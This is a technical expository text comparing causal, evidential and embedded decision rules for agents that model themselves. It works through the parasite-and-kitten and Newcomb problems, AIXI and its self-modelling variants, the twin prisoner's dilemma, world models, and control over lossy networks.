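In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite if there is one. The agent is equally likely to see the doctor whether or not it is infected, so this decision is not itself evidence about infection. An infected agent that skips the doctor falls ill straight away with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten first and falls ill afterwards. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. The agent's chances of petting the kitten are the same as before.

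If the agent skips the doctor, it falls ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and meets a kitten with probability 0.6. Healthy agents meet kittens more often than infected ones, so meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from one half to one sixth.

The causal agent would pet the kitten, because petting adds 1 and changes nothing else. From that point it expects 1 − 10/6, or about −0.67. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

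$$0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times(-0.67) \approx -4.4$$

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so it goes.

The action-evidential agent would not pet the kitten. On the supposition that it refuses, its probability of infection drops from one sixth to 1/21, and its expected loss is only 0.48. But it doesn't have that evidence yet. While it decides about the doctor, it still thinks that it will fall ill at once with probability 0.4, so skipping is worth

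$$0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times(-0.48) \approx -4.3$$

and it also goes to the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent would not pet the kitten either, and it counts this as evidence from the start. Conditioning on the plan "skip the doctor, and don't pet the kitten" lowers its probability of falling ill at once from 0.40 to 10/31, or about 0.32. Skipping is now worth

$$\tfrac{10}{31}\times(-10)+\tfrac{21}{31}\times(-0.48) \approx -3.5$$

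This is better than −4, so the agent stays at home. It counts how it would treat a kitten as favorable evidence, even though it may never meet the kitten.

Everitt and colleagues explain the result this way, but the numbers result from a detail in the set-up. The agent must act twice in every case, so its policy must also include an action for after it has fallen ill, when its actions make no difference. The model gives that action a probability of one half. An infected agent therefore follows the plan with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a healthy one with probability 0.8, so the plan looks like evidence of health.

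Without the idle action, the probability that an infected agent follows the plan rises to 0.84, because most infected agents never meet a kitten and so have no chance to depart from it. Following the plan is then very slight evidence *of* infection. Skipping the doctor is worth −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor like the others.

The agent gets the intended answer if it instead conditions on being the kind of agent that would refuse a kitten if it met one. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have this disposition, the probability of infection falls to 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. So "treating one's policy as evidence" could mean updating on the fact that the actions one actually takes will match the policy, which is what the formula does. It could also mean updating on what one would do in every situation, including those that never arise, which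 is closer to the story.

In either case, a critic will say that the agent has fooled itself. It plans to refuse the kitten because of its decision theory, and if it knows this, it arguably learns nothing about parasites from refusing.

### Newcomb's problem

The parasite example makes evidential reasoning look superstitious, but Newcomb's problem has persuaded many people that such reasoning is reasonable. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb.

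An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

Everitt and colleagues treat the contents of the opaque box as the hidden state. They give each possibility a prior probability of 0.5 and make the predictor right 99% of the time. An evidential agent takes one box, because

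$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both}) = \$1{,}000+0.01\times\$1{,}000{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

A causal agent values taking only the opaque box at \$500,000 and taking both boxes at \$501,000, so it takes both. It would do the same under any other prior, because taking both boxes adds \$1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

With these payoffs, the evidential agent prefers one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think such problems are fairly common. For example, employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy, and someone who can read an AI system's source code may predict its choices very well.

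Philosophers are still divided on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents to this question favoured taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave another answer.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. They can agree that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction is made, but still hold that leaving \$1,000 behind afterward is a mistake.

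In one of Everitt and colleagues' sequential versions, the agent can pay \$300,000 before the predictor makes its prediction to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract it will take one box, and the predictor will know this, so the agent ends up with \$700,000. The causal agent signs because it expects only \$501,000 without the contract. Both evidential agents refuse because they would take one box anyway and expect \$990,000 without it.

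In another version, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. Here the evidential agents are the ones that behave strangely, because they refuse to look. An agent that has looked knows the hidden state, so its choice is no longer evidence about it and it takes both boxes. The action-evidential agent therefore expects \$501,000 if it looks and \$990,000 if it doesn't. The policy-evidential agent expects only \$11,000 if it looks, because it already counts the fact that it would take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. It would like to look and then take one box regardless, which it values at \$990,000, but it knows that it would change its mind on seeing the million. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks.

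Skyrms recounts that problems like Newcomb's convinced Jeffrey that the best choice isn't always the one with the highest evidential value. Jeffrey then proposed that an agent should choose only a *ratifiable* act, meaning one that still looks best assuming the agent has settled on it. Taking one box fails this test. If the agent has settled on one box, the million is probably there, and taking both would bring in another \$1,000.

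Jeffrey later found that this test failed in some cases, and in *Decision* he argues that Newcomb problems are not really decisions. On this account, the smoker who believes in Fisher's gene is finding out which version of the gene is causing their behavior. Ahmed therefore defends a bolder position than Jeffrey's final one.

### Which rule wins

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and ran them on five problems:

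| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten and doctor | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

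They judge a decision theory by whether its agent gets the most utility. They think an agent does that by taking one box in Newcomb's problem and petting the kitten in the parasite problem. By this standard, the causal agent fails in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents fail in the parasite problems, so neither theory can be the final answer.

This standard is less neutral than it sounds, because the winning choice depends on what "winning" means. If it means belonging to the group that does better on average, not petting the kitten wins, because those who don't pet it average −2 and those who do average −7. If it means getting more from the world as it already is, taking both boxes wins by \$1,000.

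The two problems have the same formal model. In both, a hidden state influences the agent's choice and its payoff, and one option adds a small bonus in either state. If the predictor is right 80% of the time and the transparent box holds \$100,000, Newcomb's problem becomes the kitten problem, with \$100,000 for each unit of utility. Taking both boxes corresponds to petting the kitten, and an empty box corresponds to having the parasite. So an agent that decides using only the probabilities, the payoffs and this causal graph cannot take one box and also pet the kitten.

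Anyone who wants both of those answers must be relying on a difference that the model leaves out, presumably that the predictor responds to how the agent makes decisions and the parasite does not. An agent that had always reasoned differently might have found a different amount of money in the box, but it would have been just as likely to be infected.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks instead that Newcomb cases support the causal theory and that other examples, due to Ahmed, support the evidential one. He too concludes that a new account is necessary, and he proposes judging an option by how likely it is to lead to a good outcome if everything the decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is.

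Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to how their three agents represent themselves. Each agent assigns probabilities to its own actions, but none has a model of the world that includes itself and its reasoning. If such an agent plays a game against a copy of its own program, the two will make the same move because they run the same code. A causal graph does not represent this logical connection.

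## Agents that model themselves as part of the world

An agent that plays against a copy of its own program could use what it knows about itself to predict the copy's moves. To do this, it needs hypotheses that cover both players, including its own future actions. It can get them by predicting its actions and its *percepts* (its observations and rewards) with a single model. Most theoretical work on this idea starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that leaves itself out of its model.

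### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and produce probabilities for its percepts. Each program $\nu$ starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. A world that takes 10 bits to describe therefore starts with 32 times the weight of one that takes 15. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, AIXI predicts the next percept $e$ by averaging over its hypotheses, and then updates their weights:

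$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid h,a,e)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

AIXI plans by looking for the actions with the highest expected reward under $\xi$. No computer could run it exactly, since it considers every possible program.

AIXI's hypotheses condition on its actions, as a POMDP does, but assign them no probability. AIXI therefore learns from what follows its actions and never from having chosen them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating its player. AIXI also assumes that nothing in the world can change how it chooses. A real machine's computations, however, are physical events in the world it is trying to predict.

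### Joint AIXI

The most direct remedy is to let each hypothesis generate the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each hypothesis now has a factor $\nu(a\mid h)$ for the action, so an action changes the weights before any percept arrives:

$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu'\mid h)\,\nu'(a\mid h)}$$

Treating an action as evidence gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action was more likely. This update raised the two-room agent's probability for room L from 0.80 to 0.89 when it noticed itself choosing "switch" near the magnetic field. Joint AIXI makes the same update for each action it considers, which makes it an action-evidential agent. It doesn't treat its planned later actions as evidence, so Wyeth and Hutter call the rule somewhat short-sighted.

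The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning do not apply to joint AIXI, because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. None of those hypotheses describes how it really chooses, so it might never learn to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider whether it can still learn how the world works in the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

One test of the predictor uses a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action. If the agent outputs 1, it receives 1, and if it outputs 0, it receives 0. Some sequence of actions nevertheless keeps the predictor from learning this. However long the sequence runs, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than one, so the probability of the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. AIXI does not have this problem, because "the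 percept copies the action" is one of its hypotheses and no choice of actions can reduce that hypothesis's weight.

The failure arises only from programs that stop producing output. Because of them, the predictor's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the history ends. A *normalised* predictor rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter show that after this change the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, as long as percepts keep arriving. Rescaling doesn't alter the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts, so the original predictor must therefore also have learned to give the right percept far more probability than the wrong one, while still giving the end of the history a significant probability. For example, it might assign 0.6 to the right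 percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the end of the history. Rescaling raises the probability of the right percept to about 0.998.

The positive result covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to stochastic ones, though this is still an open problem. They also leave open how joint AIXI would perform when it picks its own actions. No program can compute the harmful sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one. They have shown that an agent that treats its own actions as part of the history loses a guarantee that AIXI gets by leaving them out, but they have not shown that such an agent fails.

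They briefly describe a compromise, which is to keep only each joint hypothesis's predictions of percepts and then average them. Actions would no longer shift the weights, but some of the hypotheses would themselves be evidential predictors, and those would gain weight whenever they predicted percepts well. For any percepts, this mixture assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI or joint AIXI would have assigned.

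### Self-AIXI and the grain of truth

An agent can also predict its own actions without learning anything about the world from them. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It uses its percepts to update its beliefs about its environment, and its actions to update a separate set of beliefs about which policy it is running. To choose an action, it estimates how well things would go if it took each action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. Under additional assumptions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

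Self-AIXI's two sets of beliefs don't affect each other, so it treats its actions as interventions when it infers hidden states. In the two-room example, noticing that it tends to switch would teach it about its controller but nothing about the magnetic field.

Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if its real policy is among the policies it considers. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the general condition a *grain of truth*. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight to the process that generates its history. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the process keeps changing.

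The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose agent 1 considers a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and agent 2 does the same for agent 1. Each works out its best policy given its list. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list, we can add it, but this changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its best policy. The new policy may be missing from agent 1's list. Adding it there can change agent 1's best policy, and so on. We need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that same list.

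*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make such a list possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and that program may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than $p$ and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

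The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

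Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that may consult this oracle. It can itself be written as such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like it. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and eventually settle on the right one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

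### Beliefs about universes

Reflective AIXI can describe worlds that contain other agents like it, but it still keeps its own policy separate from the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove that separation. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about *universes*. A universe $\lambda$ generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that are predicting this one. The agent's beliefs give it two predictions:

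$$\text{self-model:}\quad \rho(a\mid h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)$$

$$\text{environment model:}\quad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

The weight $w(\lambda\mid h,a)$ in the second line is already conditioned on the action, as in joint AIXI. When the agent plans optimally, it uses only the environment model and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that model. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Each option the agent considers shifts its beliefs towards universes in which it would take that option, although its choice doesn't change which universe it is in.

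In ordinary inference, the facts don't depend on who is trying to learn them. Here they do, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior and its planning method. With a different prior, the agent would act differently and so have a different universe to learn. It therefore isn't obvious that the agent's beliefs can contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true universe nonzero probability.

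Meulemans and colleagues show two ways to ensure that they do. The first extends reflective oracles from environments to universes, but when a program runs forever without answering, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about $\rho$ itself and leaves the missing probability out. However, all agents that use it must start from the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

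If the agent's prior gives the true universe nonzero probability (the "grain of truth" condition), its predictions of its own actions and percepts both converge to the true probabilities. If the universe contains other agents of this kind, they also learn to predict each other correctly.

An agent gains nothing from having one set of beliefs instead of Self-AIXI's two if its policy and its environment are independent in its prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it then behaves exactly like an agent with separate beliefs about each. This matches the earlier result that conditioning and intervention agree when nothing hidden influences the choice. Any difference in behavior comes from *functional similarity*, which exists when knowing the agent's policy gives it information about its environment. Two AI systems built on the same base model are similar in this way, as are two animals that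 share genes, or two agents that have found the same solution to the same problem.

A small example shows what this is worth. Two players each run one of four programs, all equally likely, and the agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that they run the same one. The prior probability that both run program 1 is

$$0.5\times\tfrac14+0.5\times\tfrac1{16}\approx 0.156$$

If the agent treated the players as unrelated, the prior probability of a particular pair of programs would be $1/16$, or about 0.063. A standard result limits an agent's total expected prediction error to $-\log_2$ of the prior probability it gave to the truth. If the players run the same program, the limit is 2.7 bits for an agent that allows for a link between them and 4 bits for one that does not. If they run different programs, allowing for a link raises the limit from 4 bits to 5. These are only upper limits, but Meulemans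 and colleagues also prove that beliefs that allow for a link never predict worse than beliefs that don't, when averaged over universes according to the agent's own prior.

They argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will in any case link its beliefs about its own policy to its beliefs about its environment. A description of a world with two identical agents has to include their program only once, so it is roughly half as long as a description of a world with two different programs of similar complexity. They prove that a prior based on description length always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

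### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the *twin* prisoner's dilemma, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

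Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical embedded agents that play a game repeatedly without knowing they are identical. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other as a program drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agents care only about the present round, so neither has a reason to cooperate to earn the other's goodwill in later rounds.

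Let $\beta$ be an agent's present probability that the other is a copy, and $c$ the chance that an unrelated program would cooperate in this round. A copy will do whatever the agent does, so the expected payoffs are

$$V(\text{cooperate})=2\big[\beta+(1-\beta)c\big],\qquad V(\text{defect})=1+2(1-\beta)c$$

The terms with $c$ cancel when we subtract, and cooperating is better by $2\beta-1$. The agent should therefore cooperate when it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy.

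Each round provides evidence, because copies always make the same move and unrelated programs do so only sometimes. Let $m_k$ be the chance that a randomly drawn program would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and some made-up values for $m_k$, the agents' beliefs change like this:

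| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability that the other is a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate in the fourth. Their moves match again, so each becomes even more confident that the other is a copy, and they cooperate from then on.

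This outcome depends on the prior. Some programs always defect, so $m_k$ never falls to zero. If it levels off at 0.1, an agent that starts with $\alpha$ at or below about 0.09 never becomes confident enough to cooperate, and the two copies defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because a world with identical agents has a shorter description. That argument favours a copy over any one unrelated program, but it does not determine how much weight the many unrelated programs should have together.

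More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, with a probability as near to one as desired. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The proof covers repeated games in which the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. It requires a grain of truth and beliefs that give every action a positive probability. Both endings of the twin game are such equilibria, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate.

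### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist will say that the agents should have defected in every round. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects). The agents choose simultaneously, so neither choice can affect the other. On this view, cooperating because it is evidence that one's copy will cooperate is the same mistake as refusing to pet the kitten because refusing is evidence of good health.

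Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal theory is right for an agent that stands outside the system it is modelling. Such an agent's action is an intervention, and the agent should model it as one. But an embedded agent's deliberation is a process within the universe, so its choice is not an intervention from outside. Modelling the choice as an intervention would be artificial and would force the agent to ignore evidence about similar agents. The researchers say this can make its predictions less accurate and leave it worse off, as when two copies of an agent defect and get 1 each instead of 2 each.

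The reply is persuasive about prediction, since an agent that wants to know what its copy will do should use what it knows about itself. A causal theorist can accept this. A causal agent that knows it is facing its copy, and knows that it will defect, correctly predicts that the copy will defect too. It disagrees with the embedded agent about what the copy would do if the causal agent cooperated, and it never finds out while it keeps defecting. The dispute is therefore about which of the model's probabilities the agent should use to compare its options, rather than whether it should model itself.

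Meulemans and colleagues' framework allows either answer. They note that the agent could intervene on its actions within the universe model, so that only percepts change its beliefs about universes. They chose to condition on actions instead because this makes cooperation possible, and because current AI models that predict sequences estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

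An agent can also cooperate without modelling itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that considers the hypothesis "the world copies my move", again with prior probability $\alpha$. It ends up cooperating if $\alpha$ is above the same threshold, but it falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate. The embedded agent also cooperates, but it has a true account of why the moves match and a better reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

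They also present their agent as an alternative to functional decision theory, in which an agent evaluates what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. No one has yet defined mathematically what it means for a fixed algorithm to give an output that it doesn't give. The embedded agent avoids this problem because it is uncertain which algorithm it is running, so it can condition on each output in the ordinary way.

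### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

That uncertainty is supposed to shrink as the agent learns. After cooperating for a thousand rounds, the agent is almost certain it will cooperate again, but it still needs a belief about what would happen if it defected. It can condition on defecting only if it gives defection a positive probability, so the convergence proof requires every action to have positive probability.

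The agent's choice can then depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose the agent gives 0.999 to both players cooperating and 0.001 to both defecting. When it conditions on its own defection, it is certain that the other player defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. If the 0.001 instead goes to the case in which the agent defects and the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 3, and the agent should defect. The two sets of beliefs fit a long history of mutual cooperation equally well but lead to opposite choices.

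To remove this freedom, Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all players use one shared distribution to judge departures from their usual behaviour. This distribution describes how the players are related, for example as genetic kin or as copies. Cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium but is never a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, agents with identical beliefs about universes eventually behave almost as they would in an embedded equilibrium. But the definition takes the shared distribution as given, so someone who denies that a defecting agent should expect its copy to defect will choose a different distribution and get a different equilibrium.

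The problem is worse when the agent also has to learn its rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent that believes departing from its policy would be disastrous never departs from it, so it never discovers its mistake. The same is true of ordinary agents, which leave themselves out of their models. But an embedded agent can get stuck in a second way, because it can treat the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Agents can sometimes avoid getting stuck by exploring deliberately, for instance with Thompson sampling, but no one has yet adapted these methods to embedded agents, and random exploration can be dangerous.

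Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge other gaps between their theory and any real system. Their universal agents cannot be computed. A practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain. The agents also predict each other consistently only because they all use the same oracle, which in effect already contains the consistent answer.

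### Three things to model

An embedded agent's universe model describes what it and its environment do together. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish this from two other things that people also call world models:

- A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions.
- A model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations.
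- A model of the joint process predicts the actions and observations that will actually occur.

For each of the three, they define the smallest model that predicts perfectly. It puts two of the agent's possible histories in the same state if they lead to the same predictions. The three models predict different things, so they group the same histories differently.

Their example has a hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it as it is. After either action, a sensor reports the bit and is wrong with a fixed probability, which we set at 0.2. The agent is a simple controller that repeats a short routine. It resets, then holds. If the reading after this hold is 1, the agent holds once more before starting again. Otherwise, it starts again at once.

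The environment model has to work for every sequence of actions, including very long runs of "hold". Each reading of 1 during such a run multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one, two and three readings of 1 since a reset, including the reading right after the reset, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985. If this probability is $p$, another hold will produce a reading of 1 with probability $0.2+0.6p$, so different values of $p$ lead to different predictions. Because the run can be arbitrarily long, $p$ can take infinitely many values, and the environment model needs infinitely many states.

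The agent model needs only three, one for each step of the routine. The joint model needs five:

| State of the joint process | Probability that the bit is 1 | Next action | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about to reset | irrelevant | reset | 0.50 |
| before the first hold, last reading 1 | 0.80 | hold | 0.68 |
| before the first hold, last reading 0 | 0.20 | hold | 0.32 |
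| before the second hold, readings 1 and 1 | 0.94 | hold | 0.76 |
| before the second hold, readings 0 and 1 | 0.50 | hold | 0.50 |

The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the joint model can ignore longer runs. When the controller is about to reset, nothing it has learned about the bit helps predict what comes next, so a single state covers all histories that lead to that point.

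The joint model makes this saving by discarding information needed to predict what would happen if the controller acted differently. Suppose the controller has reset and then held twice, and all three readings were 1. If it held a third time instead of resetting, the environment model gives a probability of 0.79 that the next reading would be 1. If the last of the three readings had been 0, that probability would be 0.68. The joint model can't give either probability, because it has put both histories into the state "about to reset" and no longer distinguishes them.

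Baltieri and colleagues also construct an environment model that covers only the actions the agent might really take. In this example, it has six states. Five correspond to the states of the joint process, and the sixth is a sink for questions about any other actions. If someone asks about a third hold, the model returns a failure symbol from then on. They prove that the joint model always contains enough information to construct this restricted model, with at most one additional state. The joint model does not in general contain enough to reconstruct the full environment model.

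This limits what a planner can do with a model of its own behaviour. A deterministic controller like this one takes only one action in each state, so the restricted model returns an answer for that action and a failure symbol for the other. A planner cannot use that model to improve on the routine, because it has no second answer to compare with the first. Meulemans and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because their beliefs never rule out any action, though they may have little evidence for their beliefs about actions they rarely take.

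The joint model's small size also depends on the controller never holding a third time. If the controller had even a 1% chance of holding again whenever it would normally reset, runs of every length would sometimes occur, and the joint model would need infinitely many states too.

Baltieri and colleagues draw a lesson for researchers who look for beliefs inside trained AI systems. A network that has learned from its own runs may have a compact internal state that predicts those runs very well, but researchers still have to find out what that state represents. In the reset-and-hold world, a researcher could test this by forcing a third hold and checking whether the network's prediction depends on the earlier readings.

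## What an agent loses by not knowing its past actions

A record of past actions cannot hurt an agent that makes the best possible use of it, since the agent could always ignore it. How much the record helps depends on the agent's sensors and on what its actions do. The two-room agent was 90% sure of its location with a record and 73% sure without one, but a better sensor would have narrowed that gap.

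### A direct comparison in two mazes

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares the two designs by experiment. According to the paper, nobody had clearly done this before. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind in two small mazes. The goal was the end of the left arm in a T-shaped maze and the opposite corner in a 3×3 grid. The agents could always see which tile they were on, and each move had a fixed effect. But they started with a random model of those effects and had to improve it after every episode.

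| | T-maze | 3×3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 3 | 4 |
| Candidate action sequences | 64 | 256 |
| Best sequences | 1 | 6 |
| Episodes | 100 | 180 |
| All action-aware agents reach the goal | from episode 33, with a few lapses | at episode 37, then a decline |
| All action-unaware agents reach the goal | from episode 36 | at episode 38, then a steeper decline |

In the T-maze, both kinds of agent found the best sequence within 20 episodes. The action-unaware agents made a few more mistakes overall, but with ten agents in each group, a gap of three episodes could easily be due to chance.

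The grid was harder for both groups of agents. After all the agents had reached the goal, the success rate fell below 50% in some episodes, and the action-unaware agents had the deepest drops. Both groups soon recovered, and from about episode 60 their success rates mostly stayed above 60%. Both groups came to rate some poor action sequences as more probable than the best ones, because the expected free energy of the poor sequences had become too low. Since this also happened to agents with a record of their past actions, the missing record can't be the main cause of the decline, though it may have made it worse.

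The two kinds of agent differ more clearly in their variational free energy, which is low for sequences that fit the observations. At the end of an episode, an action-aware agent's candidate sequences all share one known past, so they all have the same free energy. For the action-unaware agents in the T-maze, the best sequence usually had the lowest free energy, but its free energy spiked in episodes where some agents had acted differently. In the grid, the agents chose among six equally good routes, so the free energy of each route rose and fell throughout training. These fluctuations occurred because the agents took different routes and could tell from their observations which one they had taken, not because they learned badly.

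The mazes were nearly ideal for the action-unaware agents. An agent that can see its tile knows where it is, whatever it did before. It needs to know its past actions only to learn what they do and to keep track of which sequence it has been following. Once it has learned the effects of its moves, it can usually infer those actions from its observations. If it was on the centre tile and is now on the tile to the left, it must have moved left. Some doubt remains only where walls block more than one move, because those moves all leave the agent in the same place. By the end of training, both kinds of agent had learned nearly identical models of what their moves did.

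The comparison may also be flawed. The paper lists the commands for repeating the experiments, and only those for the action-unaware agents set an option for the agents' preferences. If that option isn't the default, the two groups differed in their preferences as well as in their knowledge of past actions.

### Commands that may not arrive

Control engineers have studied agents that have noisy sensors and are unsure which of their actions took effect. Suppose a controller sends commands to a motor over a wireless network that sometimes loses them. The controller remembers what it sent, but it may not know what the motor did. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) compares networks that acknowledge each command that arrives with networks that don't. In the paper's model, the motor does nothing when a command is lost, and the network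 can lose sensor readings too.

In the notation used earlier for the Kalman filter, the state changes as

$$s_{t+1} = F s_t + \nu_t B a_t + w_t$$

where $\nu_t$ is 1 if the command arrives, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 if it doesn't. With acknowledgements, the controller finds out $\nu_t$ before it makes its next estimate. The input then cancels out of the prediction error, as in the ordinary Kalman filter, and the separation principle holds.

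Without acknowledgements, the controller has to predict with the average input, $p\,a_t$. Take the cart from the earlier example, with $F = B = 1$. The error of the prediction is

$$s_{t+1} - \bar m = (s_t - m_t) + (\nu_t - p)\,a_t + w_t$$

The action no longer cancels. Since $\nu_t - p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\bar P = P_t + W + p(1-p)\,a_t^2$$

The agent again estimates the cart's position at 10 metres with a variance of 4, and the motor adds noise with a variance of 1. Commands arrive with probability 0.8. If the agent sends "5 metres forward" and gets an acknowledgement, it predicts a position of 15 with a variance of 5. If it learns that the command did not arrive, it predicts 10, also with a variance of 5. If it doesn't learn whether the command arrived, it predicts 14 with a variance of 5 + 0.16 × 25 = 9. With the same uncertainty, a command of 10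 metres would raise the variance to 21, while sending no command would leave it at 5.

The agent therefore has a reason to consider its own future uncertainty when it chooses a command. Suppose it wants to keep the cart near zero. A large command may bring the cart closer to zero on average, but it also makes the agent less sure where the cart is, which will make its next command worse. After a sensor reading with noise variance $V$, the variance in the filter that Schenato and colleagues use is

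$$P_{t+1} = \frac{\bar P\,V}{\bar P + V}$$

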